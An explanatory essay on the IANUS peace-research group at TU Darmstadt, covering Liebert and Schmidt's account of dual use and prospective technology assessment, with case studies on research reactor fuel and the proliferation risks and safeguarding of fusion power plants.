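# IANUS at TU Darmstadt: dual use and prospective technology assessment

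## What is IANUS, and what did its researchers mean by dual use?

IANUS is a network for scientific and technical peace research at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) in Germany. The letters stand for the German name of the Interdisciplinary Working Group on Science, Technology and Security, and also spell the name of the two-faced Roman god. Its members have worked mostly on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on the civilian research that can lead to them. Two of them, the physicist Wolfgang Liebert and the physicist and philosopher Jan C. Schmidt, developed a general account of why technologies have wanted and unwanted sides, and a method, prospective technology assessment, for examining those sides while research is still under way.

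### The group and its two theorists

IANUS came out of the peace movement of the 1980s. According to TU Darmstadt's *History of IANUS*, professors Kankeleit (physics), Nixdorff (biology), Ipsen (economics) and Krabs (mathematics) started it as a research project funded by the Volkswagen Foundation. The university's *Welcome to IANUS* page instead credits students and research assistants with the initiative. IANUS became a central unit of the university in 1993 and won the Göttingen Peace Prize in 2000. For more than two decades, its members met for two hours every week to argue about methods, discuss talks and turn vague worries into research questions, as Lederer, Nordmann and Reuter recall in *IANUS im FiF und darüber hinaus* (2018).

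At the start of 2018 the university dissolved IANUS as an independent institution and moved it into the Forum for Interdisciplinary Research, which encourages research but does none itself. Lederer and colleagues, three Darmstadt professors who were trying to revive the group, mainly blame a change in how universities work. Funders now pay for projects that end in a publication, and a standing weekly conversation fits that model badly. They also concede that IANUS missed its chances to renew itself. What remains is a funding line, an annual prize, a programme of events and two professorships, one in computer science and one, since 2024, in physics.

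Liebert took his doctorate in physics at Frankfurt in 1990, with a thesis on chaotic time series and the dynamics of the heart, and joined IANUS the same year. The *Curriculum Vitae* published by BOKU, the University of Natural Resources and Life Sciences in Vienna, lists him as scientific director of the group from 1999 to 2012. He then took a chair at BOKU and has since retired. Schmidt took his doctorate in physics at Mainz in 1999 and qualified as a professor of philosophy at TU Darmstadt in 2006, according to Hochschule Darmstadt's *Prof. Dr. Jan C. Schmidt*. The profile by his publisher, Hirzel, *Prof. Dr. Jan Cornelius Schmidt*, lists him at TU Darmstadt's philosophy institute and its centre for interdisciplinary technology research, and then at Georgia Tech in Atlanta. Since 2008 he has been a professor at Hochschule Darmstadt, a university of applied sciences separate from TU Darmstadt.

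Both men write for the field of technology assessment, the interdisciplinary study of a technology's likely consequences, usually as advice to policymakers. The US Congress set up an office for it in 1972, and the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, has had one since 1990. Armin Grunwald, one of the field's leading theorists in Germany, gives it three cornerstones: studying consequences, giving advice and keeping to scientific standards. A conventional study often starts when competing technical solutions already exist, and compares them. Liebert and Schmidt (2018), in *Ambivalences at the core of the scientific-technological dynamic*, accept the cornerstones but think they are incomplete. Technology assessors recognise that a technology can have both good and bad consequences, but in Liebert and Schmidt's view they rarely ask how far this conflict already lies in the science and engineering.

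### Peace as a guiding value

In the 1980s, even a technical university expected its natural scientists to keep values out of their research. The classic defence of that rule comes from the sociologist Max Weber. As Lederer and colleagues retell it, a tumour researcher, as a researcher, has no view on whether health is better than sickness, and supplies conditional knowledge such as "if you want to cure this cancer, this treatment will work." Peace research can take the same form, as in "if you want to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, this reactor design will help." But so can research into which variant of an animal virus would kill civilians most efficiently, and Weber's rule gives scientists, as scientists, no reason to prefer one to the other.

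IANUS wanted its research to meet the ordinary standards of natural science and also to serve peace. In his speech accepting the Göttingen prize, *Naturwissenschaftliche Zugänge zur Friedensforschung an der Hochschule*, Liebert (2000) took Kant's sentence "there shall be no war" as the group's programme, but added that not all its members would call themselves pacifists. He stated the position so plainly because an antimilitarist journal had just described IANUS as close to weapons research.

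Lederer and colleagues offer several justifications. One is close to a matter of taste, since they prefer the picture of a researcher desperate to find a cancer therapy to that of a detached intellectual juggling set problems. Their main argument, which is about method, is that a physicist who wants to call a reactor safe has to study the political conditions under which it will run. The same nuclear power station can meet the strictest safety standards in Germany and be a danger to the world in a country wrecked by civil war, a point that Matthias Englert, formerly of IANUS, worked out for Ukraine. Lederer and colleagues compare this with astronomy, where Galileo did better than Ptolemy because he allowed for the movement of the place he was observing from.

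The reactor example is a good argument for having political scientists and nuclear engineers work together. It is a weaker argument against Weber, who could add the civil war to the condition and say that anyone who wants a reactor that stays safe in a war should build this one or none. Weber also allowed scholars' values to decide which questions they take up. The commitment to peace plausibly adds persistence, because researchers who hold it keep asking about weapons when no client is paying for the answer.

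### Dual use and the other ambivalences

In export law, dual use is a property of goods. CNTR (2024), a research cluster on arms control in Frankfurt, Darmstadt and Giessen, gives the usual definition, under which a machine, software or a basic technology is dual-use if it has both a legitimate civilian use and a military one. Since many things would qualify, the good must also be a key element of military capability. Which goods meet this condition changes over time. For example, Cold War rules restricted computer processors that hardly anyone would control today. The term is also used more broadly for well-meant research that has no military application as such but that terrorists, criminals or an illegal weapons programme could abuse.

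Liebert and Schmidt treat dual use as one of five types of ambivalence. They take the term from the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who used it for the experience of achieving a goal and then discovering that the result is something else, perhaps even an obstacle to the goal.

| Type | What is in conflict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effects against consequences | A good effect that people wanted, and a harm or risk that comes with it | First-generation biofuels promised to help the climate, but the crops compete with food for land |
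| Dual use | Two possible uses of one technology that people judge differently | Satellites that survey the Earth also help armies plan wars |
| Success | A product that is harmless in ones and twos, and harmful in millions | The car, with its exhaust fumes, road deaths and demand for oil |
| Promises | What researchers say a technology will do, and what it can do | Herbicide-resistant crops, whose promised advantages had not appeared 20 years after their introduction |
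| The effects themselves | A technology that works as planned, and doubt whether the effect is desirable at all | Gene drives, which push an altered gene through a wild population |

Dual use in this scheme need not involve an army. Big data, another example, can help a health ministry plan while leaving patients with no privacy. The types also differ in how well they support the researchers' central claim, that ambivalence lies in the technical core: the principles, materials, experiments and designs on which a technology rests. Satellites support the claim well, since one camera in one orbit serves both purposes. Exaggerated promises support it less well, because they lie in what people say about a technology, even though exposing them requires examining the technical core.

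Some of the writers Liebert and Schmidt draw on thought ambivalence was inescapable. The philosopher Günther Anders, for example, called it naive to suppose that science could wipe off its second face like a spot of dirt. Liebert and Schmidt are less fatalistic and ask, for each technology, whether its ambivalence is at least partly avoidable and whether a different design would reduce it. In the group's magazine, IANUS (2019), the editors took a similar view. They were less interested in the observation that any useful technology can be misused than in the challenge of thinking about misuse during development and perhaps making it harder.

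### Why "it depends on the user" is incomplete

Liebert and Schmidt name uranium enrichment as a leading case of dual use. It is a good test of the common view that technology is neutral and the user decides how to apply it.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, which most power reactors and uranium bombs need in a higher concentration. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Reactor fuel usually contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons material around 90 per cent. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 in many small steps, and the same process can produce either material.

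Simple counting shows how close the two products are. Take 140 atoms of natural uranium, one of which is uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent, an ideal plant has to remove 115 of the 139 unwanted atoms. To reach 90 per cent, it has to remove nearly all of the remaining 24. Measured this way, a producer of ordinary reactor fuel has already gone more than four-fifths of the way to weapons material. (Real plants are less tidy, and atoms removed are only a rough measure of effort.)

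The user matters, because the operator decides how far to enrich the uranium. But suppose two governments have equally peaceful intentions, and one generates its electricity with uranium enriched in its own plant while the other uses wind turbines. If worse governments replace both, only the one that takes over the enrichment plant inherits most of the route to a bomb. The original intentions were the same in both countries, so the difference must come from the technology. Liebert pointed out in 2000 that technologies are hard to banish once people have mastered them, and that dangerous know-how comes with trained experts, specialised machines, laboratories and institutions.

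Design also matters because it limits what users can do with a technology, whatever their intentions. Research reactors can run on weapons-grade uranium or, with suitable fuel and a suitable core, on uranium well below that grade. Liebert worked on this choice for years and advised the German environment ministry on it during the licensing of a research reactor in Munich.

CNTR explains that dual-use rules have to consider both an object and its purpose, and that purposes are much harder to establish. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most states to acquire nuclear weapons while supporting the spread of civilian nuclear energy. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons include purpose in their definitions of the banned weapons, but largely leave it to member states to interpret that purpose. Saying that it all depends on the user leaves open who judges the user and on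 what evidence.

Liebert and Schmidt cite nuclear technology as a field where relying on better design seems hopeless, because attempts to relieve one ambivalence produce another. Heavy-water reactors, for example, can run on natural uranium and so need no enrichment plant, but their spent fuel contains plutonium, the other main material for bombs.

### Dual use as a funding policy

Governments can also create dual use deliberately. Liebert has written about this since the 1990s, including in *Stellungnahme zum Thema „Forschungssicherheit“* (Liebert 2025), a statement to the Bundestag's research committee for a hearing on 5 November 2025. He separates fields that began as military and found civilian uses, such as rocketry, from fields that began as civilian and have military potential, such as microelectronics and lasers. He distinguishes both from research that a government deliberately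 plans and funds for civilian and military purposes together. A government cannot rule out military uses of lasers, but it can decide whether to run a civilian laser programme with the army's wishes in mind.

His evidence went back to West Germany in the 1980s, when the research, economics and defence ministries agreed on joint programmes in microelectronics and information technology. In 1994 Liebert, Rainer Rilling and Jürgen Scheffran traced such agreements through government sources. They concluded, as Streibl (2012) quotes them in *It's a Challenge*, that the seemingly unavoidable ambivalence was a "soberly planned strategy" concealed by secrecy. They also listed questions to ask about a doubtful project: who pays for it and with what intention, who does the work, how close it comes to a military application, and what the result can actually be used for.

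Governments had understandable motives. Streibl notes that each new generation of weapons cost more, that governments feared losing ground to Japan, which spent little on arms, and that civilian and military electronics often use the same parts. CNTR adds that joint production makes products such as processors and aircraft engines cheaper for everybody.

Liebert counters that dual-use funding creates grey zones in which junior researchers no longer know where their work is heading. It would also bring secrecy, vetting and limits on foreign partners into universities that have had none of these, and he notes that the European Commission expects such measures. Most sharply, he asks whether Germany can consistently condemn dual use in emerging economies as abuse while promoting it at home as innovation. A defender would probably reply that a democracy arming itself lawfully is different from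 a secret weapons programme. That may be right, but it makes the assessment depend entirely on judging the user.

### The dispute since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which Chancellor Olaf Scholz called a *Zeitenwende* (a historic turning point), made Liebert's position much harder to hold in Germany. Many German universities have a civil clause, a commitment to research only for peaceful or civilian purposes. By Liebert's account, the engineering academy acatech and others have been calling since 2022 for these clauses to be abolished. In May 2023, the federal research ministry still defended them as a matter for universities to decide for themselves. In January 2024, the European Commission proposed opening its civilian research funding to dual use. Two months later, the German ministry published a position paper that Liebert reads as a plan to revive dual-use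 funding and get around the clauses.

One argument against separating civilian from military research is that the separation no longer works. Philippi (2026) supplies much of the evidence in *Technikfolgenabschätzung in der ,Zeitenwende‘*, although she does not call for an end to civil clauses. Enriched uranium is hard to get, but pathogens occur in nature, powerful computers are everywhere, and people can learn the skills. Developers also build components for others to recombine, so a civilian sensor system can become part of a military one. Research institutions adopted civil clauses when military applications depended heavily on those institutions, but companies such as Alphabet and OpenAI now do their own research.

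The other part of the argument is that separation is wrong even where it works. Philippi cites 2022 recommendations by the national academy Leopoldina and the German Research Foundation, which warn that not doing research can also be dangerous, for instance when it prevents the development of protective measures. On this view, research for defence can be an ethical duty. Philippi adds that responsible and participatory shaping of technology depends on democratic conditions, and that these must be defended.

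Liebert replies that the boundary should be kept "as far as possible". In his view, civil clauses can be useful without being a perfect filter, because they spare individual researchers from deciding alone and give a university a place to argue about particular projects, provided that people who know about arms control and technology assessment take part. This fairly answers the complaint about workability, since a forum for doubtful cases becomes more useful as those cases multiply. It does little to answer the argument from defence. In his statement to the Bundestag, he never mentions Russia or explains how a country that needs new military technology should get it if its universities won't work on it.

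Philippi starts from that need but worries that weapons built for deterrence can also serve an attack, and that people who get used to rearmament may stop noticing this. She wants technology assessors to assess military technology too, using Liebert and Schmidt's analysis of ambivalence to consider both sides. She admits that their forecasts could then serve military planners, as Herman Kahn's studies of nuclear escalation did. Germany's annual peace report, the Friedensgutachten (2026), also treats dual use as inherent in many technologies and calls for a new balance between freedom of research, economic dynamism and international security. IANUS raised the question at its own university on 11 February 2026, when TU Darmstadt invited researchers to an evening on their current security-related research and how to organise it in future.

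## How does prospective technology assessment work?

In prospective technology assessment (ProTA), assessors examine a technology during the research that leads to it. This is difficult because nobody yet knows what the technology will do. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) contains the standard statement of this problem, and Liebert and Schmidt developed their method by critiquing his argument.

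### The Collingridge dilemma

Early on, people can easily change a technology but cannot foresee its social consequences. By the time they know the consequences, the technology is so much a part of the economy and of daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. When there were only a few hundred cars, for example, a government could easily have restricted them but had little reason to. By the time exhaust fumes and road deaths had become serious problems, people had arranged houses, jobs and an oil industry around driving. Collingridge called this entrenchment, meaning that technologies come to depend on one another, so that it is hard to change one of them alone.

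Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to keep technologies controllable, so that societies could still correct mistakes after discovering them, rather than to seek better forecasts. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, value this advice but warn that anyone who took his criteria seriously might end up developing no new technologies. Unlike Collingridge, they don't believe the dilemma can be eliminated completely, and they look for ways to deal with it instead. They argue that it rests on three assumptions that have become hard to defend since Collingridge did his case studies in the 1970s and earlier.

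The assumption about time is that innovation runs in a line from science to technology to the market. "Early" and "late" are positions on this line, although Collingridge is vague about where they lie. This linear model has no feedback loops and leaves out the people and institutions involved.

The assumption about knowledge is that only facts about consequences count, preferably quantitative ones. Under this assumption, someone who assesses a technology early has no facts to work with, because the consequences lie in the future.

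The assumption about power is that technology is controlled from outside, by a government that observes it, predicts its course and corrects it, much as an engineer would treat a machine tool. This leaves out the possibility that researchers might change direction themselves.

Collingridge criticised some of this later in the same book, arguing against a one-sided idea of knowledge and against leaving decisions to experts. Liebert and Schmidt therefore partly agree with him. The German ethics centre DRZE, in its entry *Collingridge dilemma*, even lists their paper as a defence of his approach.

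### What technoscience changes

Liebert and Schmidt doubt the three assumptions because they think research has become what they and other philosophers call technoscience. Nordmann's *A forensics of wishing* (2010) defines technoscience as research that, unlike traditional science, makes no attempt to separate describing the world from intervening in it. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider intervene on a huge scale, but they take great trouble to show that the particle they have detected is not a product of their apparatus. A pharmacologist who makes a substance that widens arteries has no use for this distinction. The substance works, and it would be pointless to sort out how much of the effect is due to nature and how much to human action.

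The pharmacologist also has a purpose from the first day, and has probably written it into a grant application. Liebert and Schmidt build on this. If purposes drive research from the start, an assessor can examine them before any consequences exist. The intended application already guides work in the laboratory rather than coming in at a later stage. Researchers, funders and programme managers hold these purposes and can revise them from within.

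It is debatable how new this is. Nordmann points out that alchemy, pharmacy and forestry were always technosciences, and that the real change is that people no longer treat pure science as the ideal. This hardly weakens Liebert and Schmidt's argument, which only requires that much of today's research has a purpose.

A bigger gap is that a technology can have consequences unrelated to its purpose. The chemists who developed CFCs wanted a non-toxic, non-flammable refrigerant. An assessor who examined that purpose would have approved of it without learning that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

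Schmidt (2022) offers a partial answer in *Technology and the future*. Many new technologies build on or combine older ones, so people often know more about the likely side effects than the dilemma suggests. He gives future nuclear technology as an example. I expect this approach to work well for a new reactor and worst for technologies unlike any before them, where the dilemma is most serious.

### The four orientations

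In a companion paper of the same year, *Towards a Prospective Technology Assessment*, Liebert and Schmidt respond to the three assumptions with three requirements. An assessment should start early, examine intentions and potentials, and help shape the research. Schmidt's 2022 version adds a fourth requirement, orientation to the technoscientific core.

| Orientation | What the assessor asks | Who takes part | What comes out |
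|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage | Which choices of topic, method and material are still open? | People who set research agendas, and the scientists who advise them | A list of choices to examine before they become hard to reverse |
| Intentions and potentials | What is the research for, and could it achieve that? | Researchers and the wider public | Realistic possibilities, separated from hype, and an account of what nobody knows |
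| Shaping | Is there a different route, or a better goal? | Scientists, engineers, politicians, university leaders and programme managers | Alternative designs or directions for the research |
| Technoscientific core | Which principles, materials and experiments does the technology rest on, and which values have guided the design? | Scientists and engineers from the field | A judgement about which wanted and unwanted features come from the core itself |

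Schmidt prefers to speak of assessing science or knowledge rather than technology, because the work starts well before there is a finished product. The idea already appeared in a forerunner, a 2003 volume edited by Bender and Schmidt, whose German subtitle refers to a prospective assessment of science and technology.

Intentions and potentials need separate treatment because a research group may aim for something impossible or make possible something it never intended. Schmidt relies on the precautionary principle for the many cases in between, where knowledge is uncertain but still matters.

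The shaping orientation differs most from ordinary policy advice, in which an uninvolved expert reports to a politician. In ProTA, the people who receive the advice also help to produce it. Schmidt justifies this by arguing that nobody can steer science from outside the way planners of the 1960s and 1970s hoped to, but that people inside it can still influence its direction.

CFCs show why the core deserves an orientation of its own. They hardly react with anything, which makes them safe in a kitchen but also lets them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. Nobody could have discovered this by asking the chemists about their intentions, but someone might have by asking where such a stable gas ends up. Even then, the answer would not have explained the chemistry of the ozone layer.

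### A dual-use assessment, worked through

A prospective dual-use assessment applies the four orientations to the question of what harm people could do with the results of a line of research and which technical or social measures could limit it. For any ambivalence, Liebert and Schmidt also ask in *Ambivalences at the core of the scientific-technological dynamic* how well the technology tolerates errors and whether several kinds of ambivalence occur together.

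Suppose a university plans a research reactor to supply neutrons for studying materials, the kind of project on which Liebert advised. The intentions are harmless, but an assessor also considers how the reactor or its fuel could be misused. A compact core with a high density of uranium-235 gives an intense neutron beam, and the easiest way to build such a core is with weapons-grade uranium. A thief or a later government could use the fresh fuel for a bomb without needing an enrichment plant.

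The next step is to find out what in the design creates the problem. The core needs a certain amount of uranium-235 in a certain space, but it does not need a particular enrichment. Below 20 per cent, experts usually consider uranium impractical for bombs. At that level, the fuel must contain four and a half times as much uranium as at 90 per cent to provide the same amount of uranium-235. (In practice it needs slightly more, because the additional uranium-238 absorbs neutrons.)

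The dual-use question is now one for materials scientists, who can say whether they know how to make fuel that dense. If they don't, physicists can calculate how much intensity a larger core would lose, and the funder can accept the loss or pay for fuel research first. Guards and inspections are the social measures. All this is fairly cheap while the reactor exists only on paper. Once builders have poured the concrete around a core for highly enriched fuel, the university is in the late phase of Collingridge's dilemma, when changing the technology is difficult and expensive.

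The uranium example makes the method look better than it is, because physicists have understood uranium for decades. For less familiar fields, Liebert and Schmidt suggest first working out what type of technology is emerging. Some technologies can cause a catastrophe when they fail or when people use them. Others intervene deeply in natural processes, with effects that spread far and are hard to undo. A third type could transform society. They hope that each type will have typical ambivalences, so that an assessor can suspect trouble before anyone has confirmed the chain of causes. In 2018, they still described this as a distant goal and said that their types overlap and need more work.

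### Preservation and unfolding

After finding out what a technology might do, an assessor still has to judge whether that would be good. Liebert and Schmidt base this judgment on two principles from philosophers with very different temperaments.

The preservation principle comes from Hans Jonas, who asked people to act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He thought of responsibility as one-sided, with scientists having duties to future generations, animals and the natural environment, none of which can owe them anything in return. He also recommended a "heuristics of fear", which means taking possible harms seriously as a guide to what is worth protecting. Since knowledge itself can lead to harm, he wanted this reflection to begin where scientists produce knowledge.

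The unfolding principle comes from the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch and his *Principle of Hope*. Assessors who apply it start from what is wrong with the present and ask how people would like to live. Bloch hoped for an "alliance technology" that would serve people and work in harmony with nature, an idea that *Renaissance der Allianztechnik?* traces back to Schelling and the Romantics. His principle complements that of Jonas, which alone would give an assessor a reason to stop research but hardly any reason to start it.

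Neither principle settles whose idea of a good future should count. Schmidt leaves this to discourse ethics, the tradition of Jürgen Habermas, in which people debate what everyone could accept and no one uses power over the others. They need not agree. A well-argued dissent can also help those who decide. Schmidt wants their decisions always to be reversible.

Weighing consequences also has a place, because good intentions are not enough, but Schmidt is wary of it. He thinks people who only compare benefits and harms tend to seize an alleged opportunity as long as nobody has proved a risk, and may never ask whether the goal was worth pursuing.

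In *The role of ethics in an early assessment and shaping of technology*, Liebert and Schmidt (2024) still base the method on both principles. They report using it in projects on nuclear technology, energy, nanotechnology, synthetic biology and AI.

### How ProTA differs from its relatives

By 2010, other assessors had also begun to study technologies earlier in their development, and Schmidt acknowledges that several of their approaches are similar to prospective technology assessment. Constructive technology assessment feeds insights about possible effects back to the people who develop and use a technology. *Constructive Technology Assessment* quotes Johan Schot and Arie Rip, who wanted to reduce "the human costs of trial and error learning". In real-time assessment, social scientists work alongside natural scientists from the start and observe how values enter an innovation. Hermeneutic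 assessment, associated with Armin Grunwald, deals with technologies about which too little is known to make predictions, and examines what people's visions of them mean today.

ProTA shares something with each of these approaches. It differs mainly in how much physics, chemistry or biology it requires, because its assessors have to judge whether a vision is achievable and which of its problems lie in the technoscientific core. It also states its ethical principles openly. These are differences of emphasis, and a good constructive assessment of the research reactor could well have led to the same question about fuel.

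### Is the dilemma a problem to solve?

Alfred Nordmann, one of the three Darmstadt professors who later tried to revive IANUS, published his objection in the same journal issue as the two 2010 papers. He thinks it is a mistake to treat the Collingridge dilemma as a problem to be solved. People can act only in the present, and looking for the right moment to take hold of the future treats this ordinary human limit as an obstacle. Nordmann regards that as the typical conceit of technoscience. An assessor who shares it becomes one more technoscientist promising to shape the future, and can no longer criticise the others.

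He accepts that people change the world by trying something, watching what happens and adjusting. But creating the conditions in which the future will take place is different from deciding what it will be like. For example, new technologies will make me a different person, but that does not mean I can design myself by designing technologies.

Nordmann proposes a "forensics of wishing" instead. Its practitioners study the wishes behind a technology, whether in laboratories, popular culture or European funding bodies, and the idea of fulfilment these wishes contain. They do not estimate how probable or credible that fulfilment is. He worries that assessors otherwise make far-fetched promises seem more credible by examining them, and suspects this has happened with nanomedicine.

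Liebert and Schmidt's answer rests on the difference between control and shaping. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, they describe control as strong central power applied from outside, and shaping as the ability of many people within research to change particular lines of work. Nordmann says this distinction needs more discussion, but he also thinks their proposal appears to confirm his diagnosis.

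I think the distinction holds for cases like the reactor. Choosing a different fuel now removes a route to a bomb, whatever happens later. Nordmann's objection is stronger against Schmidt's claim that assessors can identify unintended side effects very early "in principle", which does look like an attempt to get ahead of time.

His own alternative has a serious weakness for dual use. The people in a laboratory usually want a medicine or a neutron beam, while those who might misuse the result are elsewhere and may not have thought of misusing it yet. A funder who wants to prevent misuse has to know what is technically possible, and cannot learn this from a study of wishes that leaves out credibility.

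### Who produces the problems?

The philosopher Petra Gehring made a more political criticism in 2006. According to Schmidt, she finds both technology assessment and applied ethics "blind and tame". In her view, they deal with problems one at a time and leave alone the system of science, business and power that keeps producing new ones.

Schmidt largely accepts this and presents ProTA as a response. If assessment takes place where scientists produce knowledge and makes them more critical of their own work, it can prevent some problems. That answers the complaint that assessment comes too late. His response is much less convincing on power, because its participants include politicians, university leaders and programme managers, who run the system that Gehring criticises. Schmidt himself observes that the label of a fashionable field affects funding, publications and careers. A scientist whose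 laboratory depends on such a label has a strong reason not to help an assessor challenge the field's promises, and Schmidt does not explain what would change that.

### When the two principles disagree

Schmidt calls for a balance between preservation and unfolding but gives no rule for cases where they conflict. Jonas's and Bloch's ideas are also hard to combine. Jonas chose the German title of his main book, *The Principle of Responsibility*, as a reply to Bloch's *The Principle of Hope*, and he criticised Bloch's utopianism at length in the book.

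Suppose that researchers could use a gene drive to spread an altered gene through wild mosquitoes and stop them from carrying malaria. The unfolding principle supports doing this, since a world without malaria is a clear improvement. The preservation principle counts against changing a wild species in a way that nobody may be able to undo. People could try to settle the matter through the open debate Schmidt proposes, but he also wants every decision to be reversible, which favours waiting. Waiting is also irreversible for the people who die of malaria in the meantime. The demand for reversibility also raises the problem that Liebert and Schmidt found with Collingridge's criteria, which seemed to them strict enough to stop new technology altogether.

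They have described ProTA as a framework for reflection that is still in its infancy. That is a fair description of its ethics. A research group can use it to understand why the decision about the mosquitoes is hard, but still has to make the decision itself.

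## What did the method show about nuclear fusion and synthetic biology?

Two cases show how far prospective assessment can move from technical analysis towards advice. IANUS physicists studied nuclear fusion from 2008 to 2011, long before anyone could build a commercial fusion power plant. In *Technology and the future*, Schmidt examined synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological systems.

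### Why fusion reactors look harmless

A fusion power plant would get its energy by joining light atomic nuclei, whereas today's nuclear plants split heavy ones. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Clean Energy Wire (2025), a news service on energy policy, gives the usual reasons for thinking such plants would pose almost no weapons risk. In normal operation they would produce neither uranium nor plutonium, tritium is no use for a nuclear bomb without such material, and other conceivable forms of misuse would be relatively easy to monitor.

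As evidence for this view, Clean Energy Wire quotes a 2012 study by the Princeton researchers Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston, which found that the risk can be much lower than with fission "if the fusion system is designed to accommodate appropriate safeguards". Safeguards are the inspections, measurements and accounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IANUS researchers asked whether anyone was making sure that fusion systems would be designed this way. They did not claim that fusion was worse than fission.

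### What a fusion plant could contribute to a weapon

When deuterium and tritium fuse, they release a helium nucleus and a fast neutron. Tritium hardly occurs in nature, so a fusion plant has to make its own, using the neutrons to convert some of the lithium in a lining called the blanket. But neutrons can also turn uranium into plutonium, as they do in every ordinary reactor.

A commercial plant with 1,500 megawatts of fusion power could make around 10 kilograms of weapons material a week, according to slides for a conference panel (Princeton University, 2025). The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. The weekly estimate is for deliberate misuse, since a plant that runs as intended contains no uranium to convert.

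Tritium raises a different problem because it increases the explosive power of advanced warheads, each of which needs only a few grams. *Pilotprojekt Regulatorik für Fusionsanlagen (ReFus)*, a draft report on German fusion regulation by Heitsch, Herb and colleagues (2026), cites plans for the European demonstration plant DEMO. Its operators would extract about 320 grams of tritium a day, 5 per cent more than the plant burns. Even if they measured this flow to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be about three grams a day.

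At IANUS, Liebert, the physicist Franz Fujara and the political scientist Klaus Dieter Wolf examined both problems. According to TU Darmstadt's *Proliferation-resistant design of fusion reactors*, they used computer simulations to test how far a plant could produce tritium and plutonium for diversion, and studied how governments might respond. Matthias Englert ran detailed calculations for one commercial reactor concept. In his 2014 talk *Peaceful Fusion*, he reported that the potential output of weapons-grade material was significant.

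Goldston and Glaser, in *Safeguard Requirements for Fusion Power Plants*, divide the risk of access to such material into three categories: a government could build a secret plant, secretly misuse a declared one, or openly turn a declared one over to weapons production. A secret fusion plant is hard to imagine, given the size and cost of the machines. A government that openly misused a plant would at least start with none of the material, which gives other governments some time to react. Protection against secret misuse of a declared plant depends almost entirely on inspection, and the reassuring argument is weaker here.

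International inspectors mostly track nuclear material, counting it when it enters a plant, while it is there and when it leaves. A fusion plant normally has none, so it looks harmless but does not fit the inspection rules. A state that secretly put uranium into one would still be breaking its treaty obligations, but inspectors have no established routine for checking. Englert (2025), in *Fusion and Nonproliferation*, calls the present regime "material-centric" and wants the legal status of fusion plants clarified.

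### What Franceschini and Englert recommended

In 2013 Englert and Giorgio Franceschini published a report on this gap with the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF). Its German subtitle calls for a proliferation-resistant design of nuclear fusion, one that makes the technology harder to use for weapons. PRIF's *Safeguarding Fusion Reactors* summarises the argument that existing IAEA safeguards are a good basis but do not yet apply to fusion, so governments should adapt them legally and technically. The members of ITER, the international experimental reactor under construction in France, would face the question first. They include nuclear-armed states such as China, Russia and the United States, as well as states without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and South Korea.

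The advice concerns timing as much as rules. PRIF's *Designing Proliferation-Resistant Fusion Reactors*, a description of the 2008–2011 project, raises the question of whether the early phases of a technology leave more room for action than later attempts at regulation. This question applies the Collingridge dilemma to fusion reactors.

Preparing DEMO for inspections would be cheaper during design than after construction. According to Heitsch and colleagues, its operators would have to replace the blanket about every five years. Because neutrons make the used parts radioactive, remote-controlled equipment would take them to a special maintenance building. If inspectors wanted to weigh every part on this route and test it for signs of uranium, engineers could leave space for the instruments during design and agree with the IAEA on who would read them. Adding the instruments to a finished plant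 could mean rebuilding a radioactive area by remote control while the plant earns nothing.

Fusion is nevertheless a harder case than the research reactor, where changing the fuel is enough. A deuterium–tritium plant needs neutrons to make its own fuel, so designers cannot remove them. Better design can make misuse slower and easier to notice, but the possibility of misuse remains in the technoscientific core. In *Ambivalences at the core of the scientific-technological dynamic*, Liebert and Schmidt give the "clean" fusion reactor as an example of a doubtful promise.

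### Would anyone choose fusion?

Many specialists were less worried, because fusion power was still years away and they tended to assume that a government wanting a bomb would turn to fission first as long as fission plants were running. *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding* (2024) describes the different opinions that Franceschini, Englert and Liebert gathered for a 2013 article.

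That is a good reason not to panic about fusion now, but a weaker one for postponing safeguards, because the assumption may fail just when fusion succeeds. Germany and Italy have closed their fission plants and both support ITER, so a future country with fusion and no fission is quite conceivable. Franceschini, Englert and Liebert also thought that much would depend on whether rising and declining powers could manage their rivalry peacefully and whether states still accepted the rules against nuclear weapons. These are guesses about the second half of the century, and there is much stronger evidence for the reactors' physical potential than for anyone's wish to use it.

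Another objection is that the risk exists but calls for a different remedy. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) notes that fusion lies outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty's system of safeguards, and that bringing it in would mean changing international agreements. The paper therefore considers whether each risk is immediate enough to need safeguards, or whether export controls on dual-use goods would be enough. Extending export controls would require less fundamental change, and much of this has already happened.

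Export controls are quicker to adopt, but an exporter judges the buyer at the time of sale, and a power plant may run for decades under governments the exporter never considered. Controls on sales also do nothing about a country that builds its own reactor. Export controls could usefully cover components and know-how, while inspections cover the plants themselves.

### What policymakers have taken up

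The German parliament's technology assessment office, TAB, repeated much of the IANUS analysis in *Towards a possible fusion power plant*, a study that a Bundestag committee approved in December 2024. The study concludes that a fusion plant could technically produce enough plutonium for warheads, but that the necessary conversions would be easy to detect if states developed and applied the right checks. Reliably preventing the diversion of tritium would take an extremely high level of equipment and administration. The common view that monitoring is easy may therefore hold for plutonium, once the checks are in place, but not for tritium.

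TAB also warns about laser fusion, in which lasers compress a small fuel capsule. The experiments and simulations involved can produce knowledge useful for designing nuclear weapons, and could help states get around the ban on nuclear tests. Inspectors who track materials can do little to control this knowledge. Companies in Germany are now working on laser fusion as well as on magnetic confinement, the approach used at ITER.

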